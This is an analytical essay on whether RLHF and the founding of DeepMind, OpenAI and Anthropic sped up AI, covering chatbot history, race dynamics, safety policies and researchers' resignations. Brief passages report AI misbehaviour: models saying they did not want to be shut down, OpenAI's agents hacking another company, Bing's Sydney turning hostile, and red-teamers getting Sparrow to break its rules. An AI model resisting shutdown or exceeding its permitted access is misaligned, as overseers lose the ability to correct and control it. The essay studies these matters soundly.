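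The cleanest comparison comes from Stiennon and colleagues, who asked people to choose between a model's summary of a Reddit post and the one written by the post's author. People preferred the summaries of a small RLHF model 61% of the time, but those of a supervised model ten times its size only 43% of the time. In a comparison at a larger model size, the greater length of the RLHF models' summaries explained about a third of their advantage over supervised models. On this narrow task, RLHF improved summaries more than a tenfold increase in model size did.

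InstructGPT is closer to ChatGPT. Ouyang and colleagues are best known for finding that people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. GPT-3 had not been fine-tuned, so this comparison does not test RLHF against its alternative. They also compared several models of the larger size with a common baseline, which appears to be a model fine-tuned only on human-written answers. People preferred InstructGPT to the baseline in 73% of comparisons, but preferred two models fine-tuned on public collections of language tasks in only 27% and 30%. So the choice of examples made a large difference, and RLHF added a further substantial improvement.

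Even 73% may exaggerate what a company would have lost without RLHF. InstructGPT learned from rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts, in addition to the 13,000 prompts used for imitation. A company without RLHF could have paid the same contractors to write more examples. A preference between two answers is also hard to translate into a number of users, because people who never see the answers side by side may not care about the difference.

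Sparrow's results support Habryka's point about control. DeepMind gave it 23 rules, such as not making threats, and paid people to try to make it break them. The testers succeeded in 8% of conversations, much less often than with versions that relied on prompting or supervised learning. But Google's LaMDA and Meta's BlenderBot 3 used no reinforcement learning, according to Glaese and colleagues, so companies did consider other approaches workable.

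Christiano relied on a comparison between two of OpenAI's commercial models. The company had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate examples, some of which were model outputs that people had rated highly. It trained text-davinci-003, released days before ChatGPT, with full RLHF. Christiano had seen side-by-side tests in which the newer model was only modestly better. The two may have differed in other ways, since OpenAI did not always train its models on the same data. Because the older model had also learned from human ratings, the comparison tests only the effect of reinforcement learning, not how a chatbot would have performed without any human feedback on its outputs.

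### Bing's "Sydney"

Microsoft soon provided what looked like a natural experiment. In February 2023 it added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. The chatbot, known internally as Sydney, sometimes became hostile or romantic in long conversations. Observers inferred from this behaviour that Microsoft had skipped RLHF. Habryka concluded that the next-best alternative to RLHF had produced a commercially unviable product.

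Microsoft later confirmed that Sydney ran on an early version of GPT-4. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against releasing it without more training. Microsoft's description of its safety work at the time mentioned fine-tuning, filters and simulated conversations, but not reinforcement learning. A later article in *The New Yorker* said that Microsoft had used RLHF on its version of GPT-4, with hundreds of workers rating answers, but Microsoft may have done this after the launch as a repair. Sydney probably lacked the full RLHF that OpenAI gave its own chatbots, but the public evidence doesn't show whether it had any.

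Even if Sydney had no RLHF, it differed from ChatGPT in too many other ways to be a good test. It ran on a stronger model, and Microsoft had prepared it in a hurry. It could search the web, where it found articles about its own misbehaviour. It also lost track of who had said what in long conversations, and Microsoft's first remedy was to limit their length. Sydney often repeated itself. LaMDA and text-davinci-002 did so much less, although neither had full RLHF, which suggests that Microsoft had done Sydney's supervised training badly.

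Sydney is therefore poor evidence of what careful imitation could achieve, but better evidence of what a company in a hurry might have released. Microsoft was not simply copying ChatGPT, since *Sydney (Microsoft)* traces the name to experiments in India in late 2020. Without RLHF, some companies would probably still have rushed out chatbots, and a few public failures might have made investors more cautious.

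### Later alternatives

Researchers have since found ways to learn from human choices without reinforcement learning. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023. It exploits a mathematical fact about RLHF. The model that maximises r - β log(p_new / p_old) gives each reply a probability proportional to

p_old × e^(r/β)

The model's own probabilities therefore give the scores. Suppose two replies, A and B, were equally likely before training, β is 0.5, and the trained model makes A 7.4 times as likely as B. A's score is then 0.5 × log 7.4, or 1 point, higher than B's, so a person should prefer A 73% of the time. DPO adjusts the model's probabilities until these predictions fit the choices people made, without a separate reward model.

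*InstructionCP* (2024) describes two further variations. Identity policy optimisation drops the assumption that people's choices reflect an underlying score. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation uses only labels of whether each output was desirable, so nobody has to compare two outputs.

These methods show that developers can replace the reinforcement learning in RLHF, but not that they could have done without human feedback, since all three depend on it. They are also weak evidence of what would have happened without RLHF, because DPO's inventors started from RLHF's equations. None of the three was available when OpenAI built ChatGPT.

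By 2025, developers had found other sources of reward. Anthropic had replaced some human judgements with an AI model's, and DeepSeek had mostly rewarded R1 for correct final answers, though a later stage of R1's training still used reward models based on human preferences. The leading companies publish too little about their 2026 models for outsiders to tell how much these depend on human ratings. But much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from tasks whose answers a computer can check. If RLHF brought powerful AI forward, it probably did so more by making chatbots popular, which attracted money, than by making models more capable.

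### How long the delay might have been

If Christiano alone had been absent in 2017, RLHF would probably have been delayed only briefly. Irving joined OpenAI that year, already convinced that language was the most important area for this work, and later led the team that wrote the 2019 paper. People at DeepMind also knew the method. Christiano had an obvious motive to play down any harm he had done, but his estimate of a few days' delay is consistent with this history.

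Removing everyone in the connected group is a much larger change. Böhm and colleagues would still have published their paper. GPT-3 would also have given other companies a reason to look for ways to make language models more useful, although it might not have existed, since some of the same people built it. A delay of one to three years in applying RLHF to large chatbots seems more plausible than a decade, though no unconnected team came close enough to give a firm date. The delay to a popular chatbot would have been shorter, since a company could have released a good one trained by imitation before RLHF was available.

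Each man's argument also has a consequence that counts against him. If RLHF removed a major commercial obstacle, as Habryka believed, then rivals had a strong reason to build it soon. Habryka recalls Christiano arguing that the lack of RLHF could not be such an important obstacle, because commercial researchers were not working on it. InstructGPT's results suggest that those researchers had underestimated RLHF, so their inactivity is better evidence that it would have come late than that it was unimportant.

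### What assistants are like

RLHF could also have had a trajectory effect, by changing what AI assistants are like rather than when they arrived. It does pass on the tastes of the people who give the feedback. The summarising models of Ziegler and colleagues learned to copy whole sentences from the original text, probably because the raters penalised inaccuracy but not copying. Ouyang and colleagues write that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers. One of Sparrow's rules forbade it to claim that it had feelings or opinions, and later assistants have shown a similar restraint.

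But imitation would have passed on many of the same traits, because the same companies would have written the examples. Some users complained that RLHF had made text-davinci-002 give narrow, repetitive answers, but OpenAI had trained that model by imitation. Anthropic researchers found in 2022 that models with more RLHF were more likely to say they did not want to be shut down, but large models without any RLHF said so too.

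Using another kind of feedback might have made a bigger difference. Jaques and colleagues rewarded their chatbots for cheerful replies, long conversations and the number of words users typed. If this had become the standard method, companies might have trained assistants from the start to keep people talking, rather than to give answers that raters judged helpful. This is a plausible trajectory effect, but early choices may not have lasted, because a company can fairly easily change what it rewards each time it trains a model.

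It is harder still to say whether RLHF changed which safety research people did. Christiano believes RLHF made the field more practical by giving researchers real systems to study instead of proposals for defining human values in advance. Critics answered that commercial teams would have developed RLHF anyway, so safety researchers should have worked on more neglected problems. Several people involved later led safety work elsewhere, but they might have done so without RLHF. Unlike the fields of scientists who died, RLHF has no comparison group, so the evidence doesn't strongly support either side.

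### Inevitability and the benefits

If RLHF was going to be built anyway, its early developers did less harm than Habryka feared and less good than Christiano hoped. One critic argued to Christiano that inevitable work must have had no net effect. Christiano replied that the main effect of most work in science and engineering is to get something done sooner or better.

The benefits and harms need not shrink equally, because they began at different times. Safety researchers could use RLHF on language models from 2019, whereas the investment boom began with ChatGPT at the end of 2022. If other companies would have developed RLHF by then, the early work gave safety researchers a three-year head start without bringing the boom forward. If other companies would not have developed it until 2024, the early developers also bear some responsibility for the boom.

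The value of a head start depends on what researchers could do with it. Christiano had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results on fairly small language models, but they needed models about a hundred times larger. He considered this the most compelling argument that his work had made little difference, since safety researchers could have waited for others to build RLHF and spent those years on methods that worked with smaller models.

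## The dispute over the leading AI companies

Many people who argue about RLHF have stronger views about the companies that used it. Critics say that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have brought dangerous AI closer. Defenders reply that AI was coming anyway and that these companies have made it safer. Both sides often conflate four counterfactual claims, which differ in what they remove from history.

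| Claim | What to remove | What might change |
|---|---|---|
| Founding the companies sped up AI | A whole company, from its first day | The date of powerful AI |
| Releasing ChatGPT sped up AI | One product release | Investment and rivals' haste |
| A safety-minded company at the frontier changes how AI is built | The company as it is now, with its rivals still at work | How carefully developers build and test AI |
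| One employee's choice of job matters | One person from one post | The work done there and elsewhere |

Somebody could consistently believe that founding OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by years, that releasing ChatGPT brought it forward by weeks, and that closing OpenAI tomorrow would change little because its rivals have caught up.

### Founding the companies

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015, partly because they feared that Google would control the technology. Some of OpenAI's staff left and founded Anthropic in 2021.

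People who worried about the dangers of AI helped DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays gave rise to LessWrong, introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. Sam Altman later wrote that Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn, who funds research on AI risk, invested in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first funding round.

In 2023 Habryka wrote that these communities played a substantial part in founding the three companies and probably had quite a large effect on when powerful AI would arrive. He thought he would prefer a world without the companies, though he was unsure. Asked whether he meant a speed-up of more than a decade, he called that extreme as an average and gave it about a 3% probability. Another participant expected around five years. The proposed explanation is that the companies openly aimed at general AI, which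 made it respectable to spend millions of dollars training one large model when most investors would have thought it silly.

This argument assumes that the safety community made a difference to DeepMind and that DeepMind made a difference to AI. The first assumption is weaker than it looks, because Hassabis and Legg already wanted to build general AI before they met Thiel. If they would have found another investor within a few months, the safety community had little effect on AI, even if DeepMind had a large one.

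The case for a small effect is that hardware and outside research determine how fast AI advances. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and others were working on neural networks long before any of these companies existed, and video game players were paying for better graphics chips. As computing became cheaper, more people could afford to try training a large model, and someone would eventually have done so. One participant in the 2023 discussion reasoned that even if the companies had given AI a ten-year head start, a world without them would reach human-level AI less than four years after ours, because its developers would start late but could scale up quickly on much better chips.

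Christiano reported in 2022 that many people at OpenAI and elsewhere thought hardware and outside research mattered most. He partly disagreed, because he thought OpenAI had meaningfully sped up AI and had not properly weighed the harm from this. But he also thought LessWrong's users greatly overestimated that harm.

A more specific estimate, from another discussion in 2023, is that something like ChatGPT would have arrived three to seven years later without OpenAI. The argument is that few organisations could have made OpenAI's bets on GPT-3 and RLHF, and fewer would have chosen to. But others were already moving in that direction. Google researchers had invented the transformer, and in December 2017 researchers at the Chinese company Baidu showed that errors fall predictably as networks and their training data grow. In January 2020, four months before OpenAI described GPT-3, Google described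 Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, more than GPT-2 had.

Meena came out a year after GPT-2, so Google may have learned from OpenAI. GPT-3 was also 67 times as large as Meena, and Google might have taken some time to pay for a model that size without an example to follow. Even so, a delay of one to three years fits this record better than one of seven.

The delays from removing each company also overlap. Without DeepMind there might have been no OpenAI, whose founders were reacting to Google's purchase of DeepMind, and without OpenAI there would have been no Anthropic in its present form. Adding up the three estimates would count the same years of delay more than once.

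### Computing power or ideas

A delay to chatbots need not mean the same delay to powerful AI. Suppose a company builds a chatbot like ChatGPT in 2022, and that without the company, such a chatbot would have appeared in 2026 and powerful AI in 2040. The chatbot arrives four years early, but powerful AI need not also arrive four years early, in 2036.

| | Chatbot | Powerful AI | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
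| Without the company | 2026 | 2040 | 14 |
| With it, if computing power is the limit | 2022 | 2040 | 18 |
| With it, if ideas are the limit | 2022 | 2036 | 14 |

If computing power is the only limit, powerful AI arrives when the computing power it needs becomes cheap enough. A company that spends heavily before then brings weaker systems forward but doesn't change that date. If it releases a chatbot four years early, for example, people have four more years to study it. If ideas are the limit, developers have to take a fixed series of steps, and taking one early brings forward all the later ones, including powerful AI.

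The participant who made this argument in 2023 accepted that both extremes are false, but thought reality was closer to the second and concluded that OpenAI had done more harm than good.

Even the first extreme is less favourable to OpenAI than it looks in the table, because the supply of computing power depends partly on what AI companies do. Companies built more data centres after ChatGPT because they expected to make money from chatbots. If computing power was the limit, that spending also brought powerful AI forward. The second extreme assumes that nobody else would have had the missing idea while waiting for better chips. Kaplan's account of recent progress doesn't fully fit either model, since he credits algorithms with most of the gains but says that finding better algorithms takes a lot of computing power.

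Another participant questioned whether the arrival date of powerful AI was the right thing to measure. Much of the safety research before language models assumed a very different kind of AI, so extra years of it might have achieved little. On this view, the last column of the table matters most, and OpenAI either lengthened the useful period for safety research or left it unchanged.

Faster AI progress leaves less time for preparations that depend on the calendar. Christiano pointed out that the number of people working on AI safety had been growing for reasons other than AI's progress, so if advanced AI arrived four years early, the field would be smaller when it did. He also took seriously an argument popular in OpenAI's early days, that slower progress would leave a stock of unused hardware that developers could later use to scale up abruptly. In hindsight, he thought this effect was real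 and mattered more than the direct safety work that a slower pace would have allowed five years earlier. But he thought it mattered less than the other disadvantages of going faster, including the lost time for the field to grow.

### Manheim's alternative history

David Manheim, who works on AI policy, has imagined what might have happened without these companies. In his story, Yudkowsky never speaks to Altman or Hassabis, no eminent scientist worries about AI, and nobody founds the three companies. AlexNet still succeeds, but businesses are slower to buy graphics chips for AI. Google, Microsoft and some Chinese laboratories develop transformers for translation and quietly sell language models as one more cloud service. In 2025 the models take over a lot of office work without years of hype.

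The companies then discover how much the models improve with size, at a time when chips are plentiful. By 2027 they are spending billions of dollars on very capable models. Almost nobody has studied how such systems could go wrong, and people are gradually losing control of the infrastructure the systems run. Manheim says the scenario is not evidence. He wrote it to challenge the assumption that without the leading AI companies the world would have had more time and just as much concern about safety.

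Somebody would very plausibly have noticed the value of size eventually, given what Baidu had already published in 2017. The rapid catch-up is less certain, because it requires chips to improve nearly as fast with fewer AI companies buying them. Manheim's scenario includes other buyers, such as gamers and cryptocurrency miners. He also imagines ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, licensing its technology to other firms after trouble during the pandemic. That licensing has little to do with whether anyone founded DeepMind, so a fair comparison would leave it out, and the catch-up would then be slower.

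Manheim also supposes that nobody pays for safeguards or trains models on human preferences at scale. But companies had commercial reasons to control their chatbots. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew a chatbot called Tay within a day of its release, after users got it to post offensive messages. Böhm and colleagues, who had no known link to OpenAI, trained a summariser on human ratings in 2019. The story is more convincing about research on losing control of AI, which would not have helped anyone sell a chatbot in 2020.

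The complete absence of worry is the hardest part of Manheim's world to accept. Alan Turing wrote about machines taking control decades before Yudkowsky did. Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of deep learning, recalls in *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* that he played down such arguments for years and changed his mind when ChatGPT came out. A similar chatbot would probably have alarmed some of his colleagues in Manheim's world too. They would have had less earlier research to draw on, and perhaps less time.

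### Releasing ChatGPT

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, several rivals had chatbots that the public could not freely use. Google had demonstrated LaMDA in May 2021, described a 137-billion-parameter version in January 2022, and begun letting small groups try it in a restricted app that August. It had also trained PaLM, a language model three times the size of GPT-3. DeepMind had a chatbot called Sparrow. Anthropic said in March 2023 that it had finished training the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research rather than release it.

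A few chatbots were already public. Meta had released BlenderBot 3 in August 2022, and Character.AI had opened its chatbot to everyone in September. Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on Google's chatbots and left in 2021, frustrated that Google would not release one.

Rivals responded to ChatGPT quickly. Microsoft announced its Bing chatbot on February 7, 2023. Anthropic released Claude on March 14, 104 days after ChatGPT, and Google opened Bard to the public a week later. Bard ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, so Google already had most of what it released.

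This is strong evidence that ChatGPT did little to speed up companies' ability to build a chatbot, but much weaker evidence about when people would have been able to use one. Google had held LaMDA back for a year and a half, and in December 2022 its managers told staff that wrong answers would hurt its reputation more than a start-up's. One participant in the 2023 discussions guessed that Google and others had been about six months from releasing their own chatbots, but no public plan from before ChatGPT confirms this.

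The dates also don't show how much investment would have followed someone else's release, which was part of what Christiano and Habryka disagreed about. Character.AI had been open for ten weeks without setting off an investment boom. It may have needed more time, or investors may have been waiting for a chatbot that could help with work instead of playing characters.

ChatGPT also drew public and government attention to the risks of AI, and some people credit OpenAI for this. Critics answer that a later release would have drawn the same attention at the same level of capability, but that ChatGPT did cause the race between companies. The same test should apply to both effects. A later release that alarmed the public would probably have excited investors too. A critic who attributes only the race to OpenAI has to explain why the attention would have come without ChatGPT but the race would not.

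OpenAI may have released ChatGPT when it did because of a rival. *The Atlantic* reported in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders told staff to launch a chatbot within weeks, after rumours spread that Anthropic was developing one. If so, Anthropic helped to start the race even though it had decided not to release its own chatbot.

### A safety-minded company at the frontier

Anthropic publicly justifies its existence by arguing that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier rather than leave it to people who care less. Karnofsky, who works there, says that too many of the other developers do not believe in the risks or do not want to slow down. He thinks these developers would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew, and would find it easier to recruit.

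The argument holds only if rivals would move at nearly the same speed without competition from Anthropic, but change their safety practices because of what Anthropic does. Both could be true. For example, a company might already be going as fast as its chips allow, but be glad to copy a safety test that takes few resources. However, evidence that rivals watch Anthropic closely supports the critics' fear that it speeds them up as well as the company's hope that they will adopt its safety practices.

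In 2023, before he joined Anthropic, Karnofsky published suggestions for reducing the risks of AI, one of which was a successful and careful AI company. A critic replied that people who argue "others would do it anyway" are usually too certain about what others would have done, and that they ignore effects on rivals, such as showing investors that a newcomer can compete. In the critic's view, OpenAI and Anthropic were then the only companies with such capable products in use, so OpenAI could have moved more slowly without Anthropic. The critic guessed that over nine months Anthropic's existence had led to two significant product features and brought powerful AI three to five months closer, mostly by hastening ChatGPT and GPT-4.

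Karnofsky answered that releasing a product some months early is very different from bringing powerful AI forward by as many months. He argued that research would have continued without the early release, and that the leading developers already had enough money to work at nearly full speed. Governments would also have started paying attention later. He added that he had worried about this kind of acceleration in mid-2022, but worried less once ChatGPT was out and the race had begun.

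The effect of removing a company from a counterfactual history depends on the date of the removal. A new safety-minded company could do a lot to start a race in 2021 but little to speed it up in 2026. Its founders cannot use its small effect in 2026 to justify founding the company.

Whether a few months matter depends on how much risk each month adds. Christiano guessed in 2022 that speeding up AI by a year lowered humanity's chance of survival by less than one percentage point. At one point a year, three to five months would cost 0.25 to 0.42 points, and a company that reduced the risk by half a point would be worth having. If a year cost ten points, the same company would have to reduce the risk by 2.5 to 4.2. Nobody has measured either side of this comparison. (Christiano did not take his figure as a defence of OpenAI, which he thought should not be releasing improved systems if it cared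 mainly about the long-term future.)

### Do safety practices spread?

In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied its safety measures to tests of how dangerous its models had become. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so the following May. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish such policies.

Anthropic published its safety policy before the other companies, but they may all have been responding to the same outside influences. The evaluation group now called METR had been promoting such policies and advising companies on them, and before a summit in November 2023 the British government had asked leading developers to publish theirs. Without Anthropic, OpenAI might well have written a similar policy a few months later. Anthropic's early example probably made the companies' policies more alike, and perhaps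 led some to appear somewhat earlier.

A clearer case, in the other direction, involves the pretraining loss curves that OpenAI and then Anthropic published. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026), who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic until about August, praised OpenAI for revealing such closely guarded figures with no assurance that anyone would do the same. Anthropic did eight days later. One company's disclosure plainly led to another's, although publishing a graph is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a product.

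Expensive commitments have been less durable. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Anthropic has dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. Zarkesh attributes changes like this to competitive pressure. Employees who believe the world is safer with Anthropic ahead can justify giving up a safety measure to stay ahead. The same letter credits the company with real sacrifices, including letting outside evaluators work inside it and delaying its next large training run.

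Zarkesh also thinks Anthropic has significantly sped up the race by pushing the frontier forward, by releasing models whose outputs Chinese developers trained on, and by making progress that pressed OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself. These are an insider's impressions, not measurements, but they help show what a pause by the leader would do. If the nearest rival is three months behind and keeps its pace, a leader that stops delays the frontier by three months. The delay would be longer if the rival had been copying the leader or hurrying because of it.

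Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". Comparing Anthropic with whoever would have taken its place could show that the company makes AI safer, but this would not be enough to show that AI is safe.

### "Others would do it anyway" as a justification

Every developer can be right that its rivals would build powerful AI without it. As with Ada and Ben, that does not mean powerful AI would arrive on schedule if all the developers stopped.

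The belief can also be self-fulfilling. If three companies would each slow down provided the others did, but each expects the others to carry on, all three carry on and each sees its expectation confirmed. Zarkesh suspects that Anthropic has a reason not to look too hard for an alternative, because its case for racing depends on distrusting its competitors, and its staff would find their own work harder to defend if they judged OpenAI more charitably. According to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026), Zarkesh also thinks distrust between companies limits how far Anthropic's safety standards can influence the others.

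Some evidence now suggests that rivals would be willing to slow down together. At the UN Security Council in the autumn of 2026, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave speeches that Bengio describes as very similar to his own speech calling for a slowdown. But speakers risk little by publicly supporting a joint slowdown until somebody proposes a rule that would bind them. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, also notes that companies that agreed to restrain themselves jointly could currently face antitrust claims.

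### One employee's decision

Benton describes the same reasoning among individual staff. Many safety researchers feel that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

Career advisers call this the replaceability argument. The philosopher William MacAskill, who had co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, set it out in a 2014 paper. It holds that if you turn down a job, the employer will usually hire the next-best applicant, so your impact in the job is only the difference between your work and theirs. This makes good jobs look less valuable and harmful ones less bad, so MacAskill used the argument to defend taking a lucrative but morally controversial job to give the money away.

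80,000 Hours later revised the argument. In 2015 its head, Benjamin Todd, wrote that the charity had overemphasized replaceability. Employers do not always fill a vacancy, and a replacement leaves other work undone. The charity has since advised people against taking seriously harmful jobs in almost all cases, even if they would use the money to do good.

Basic economics explains why replacement is usually partial. When one person leaves an occupation, pay rises slightly, which attracts some newcomers but also leads employers to hire fewer people. Suppose a 1% rise in pay makes employers cut jobs by d% and brings in s% more workers. Each departure then reduces employment by d/(d + s) of a job. If d and s are equal, employment falls by half a job. If the skill is rare, so that s is a quarter of d, it falls by four-fifths of a job.

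The full comparison has to include what everyone does next. Suppose Ann's safety work is worth 100 at an AI company and 60 at a non-profit, while Raj's is worth 80 at the company and 50 in his current job. If Ann stays, the total is 150. If she leaves and Raj replaces her, it is 140, a loss of 10. If nobody replaces her, it is 110, a loss of 40. This assumes that safety work inside the company is worth something. If its main effect is to help the company release risky models sooner, the values at the company are negative and Ann should leave.

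On October 8, 2026, Bengio urged researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier AI companies. He acknowledged that they have real reasons to stay, since insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he argued that safety work at the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with making the next model easier to release. He also rejected the claims that America must build advanced AI before China, and each company before its rivals, because none of them is ready to build it safely.

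Bengio also offered an alternative. LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design, had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany, and he wrote that it and similar groups lacked time and people. His warning was therefore also a recruitment appeal. But in the example above, a better-funded alternative would change Ann's answer. If her work at the non-profit were worth 90 instead of 60, leaving would be better by 20, so long as Raj replaced her.

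People who have chosen to work at the companies argue the opposite. Karnofsky thinks that a company at the frontier can develop safety measures cheap enough for its competitors to adopt. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains that he decided to help design the character of Anthropic's models because he thought it might be the most useful thing he could do. He supports restraining AI development, and takes seriously the objection that people can work on restraint better from outside the companies, which have strong reasons to resist it. He also discusses the worry that too many AI safety researchers already work at Anthropic, which could lead them to think alike.

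Safety researchers can influence an AI company from inside only while their employer allows it. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust, an account they dispute. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe work that would have been difficult from outside. Korbak, for example, was METR's technical contact during its investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company. Researchers also move between these organisations, often taking their skills and ideas with them. Korbak had come from Anthropic, Wang from Britain's AI Security Institute and Balesni from the research group Apollo.

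Resigning publicly can have an effect that the replaceability argument misses, because a replacement does the departed person's work but does not repeat the warning. On September 9, 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention surged over the following days, and that AI chiefs added to it by calling for a slowdown, so the surge cannot be attributed to Coxon alone. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) notes that others had resigned with similar warnings before, but that this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed. Their agreement may have contributed as much to the effect as Coxon's resignation did.

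Coxon's resignation seems to have persuaded other people to speak out, but there is less evidence that it persuaded them to leave. Benton wrote two days later that it had made him want to say more, but he had left Anthropic about two weeks before. Zarkesh had probably left by then too.

Bengio was asking for more than one resignation. The replaceability argument works for one person because a company can hire another qualified person, but it fails if most qualified people refuse to work there. The nearest precedent is from 2024, when both leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI, resigned and the company disbanded the team. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former colleague, estimated that summer that about half of the staff working on long-term safety had left. OpenAI still released o1 in September. But some of those who left joined other frontier companies, whereas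 Bengio wants people to leave the industry. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, joined Anthropic within weeks.
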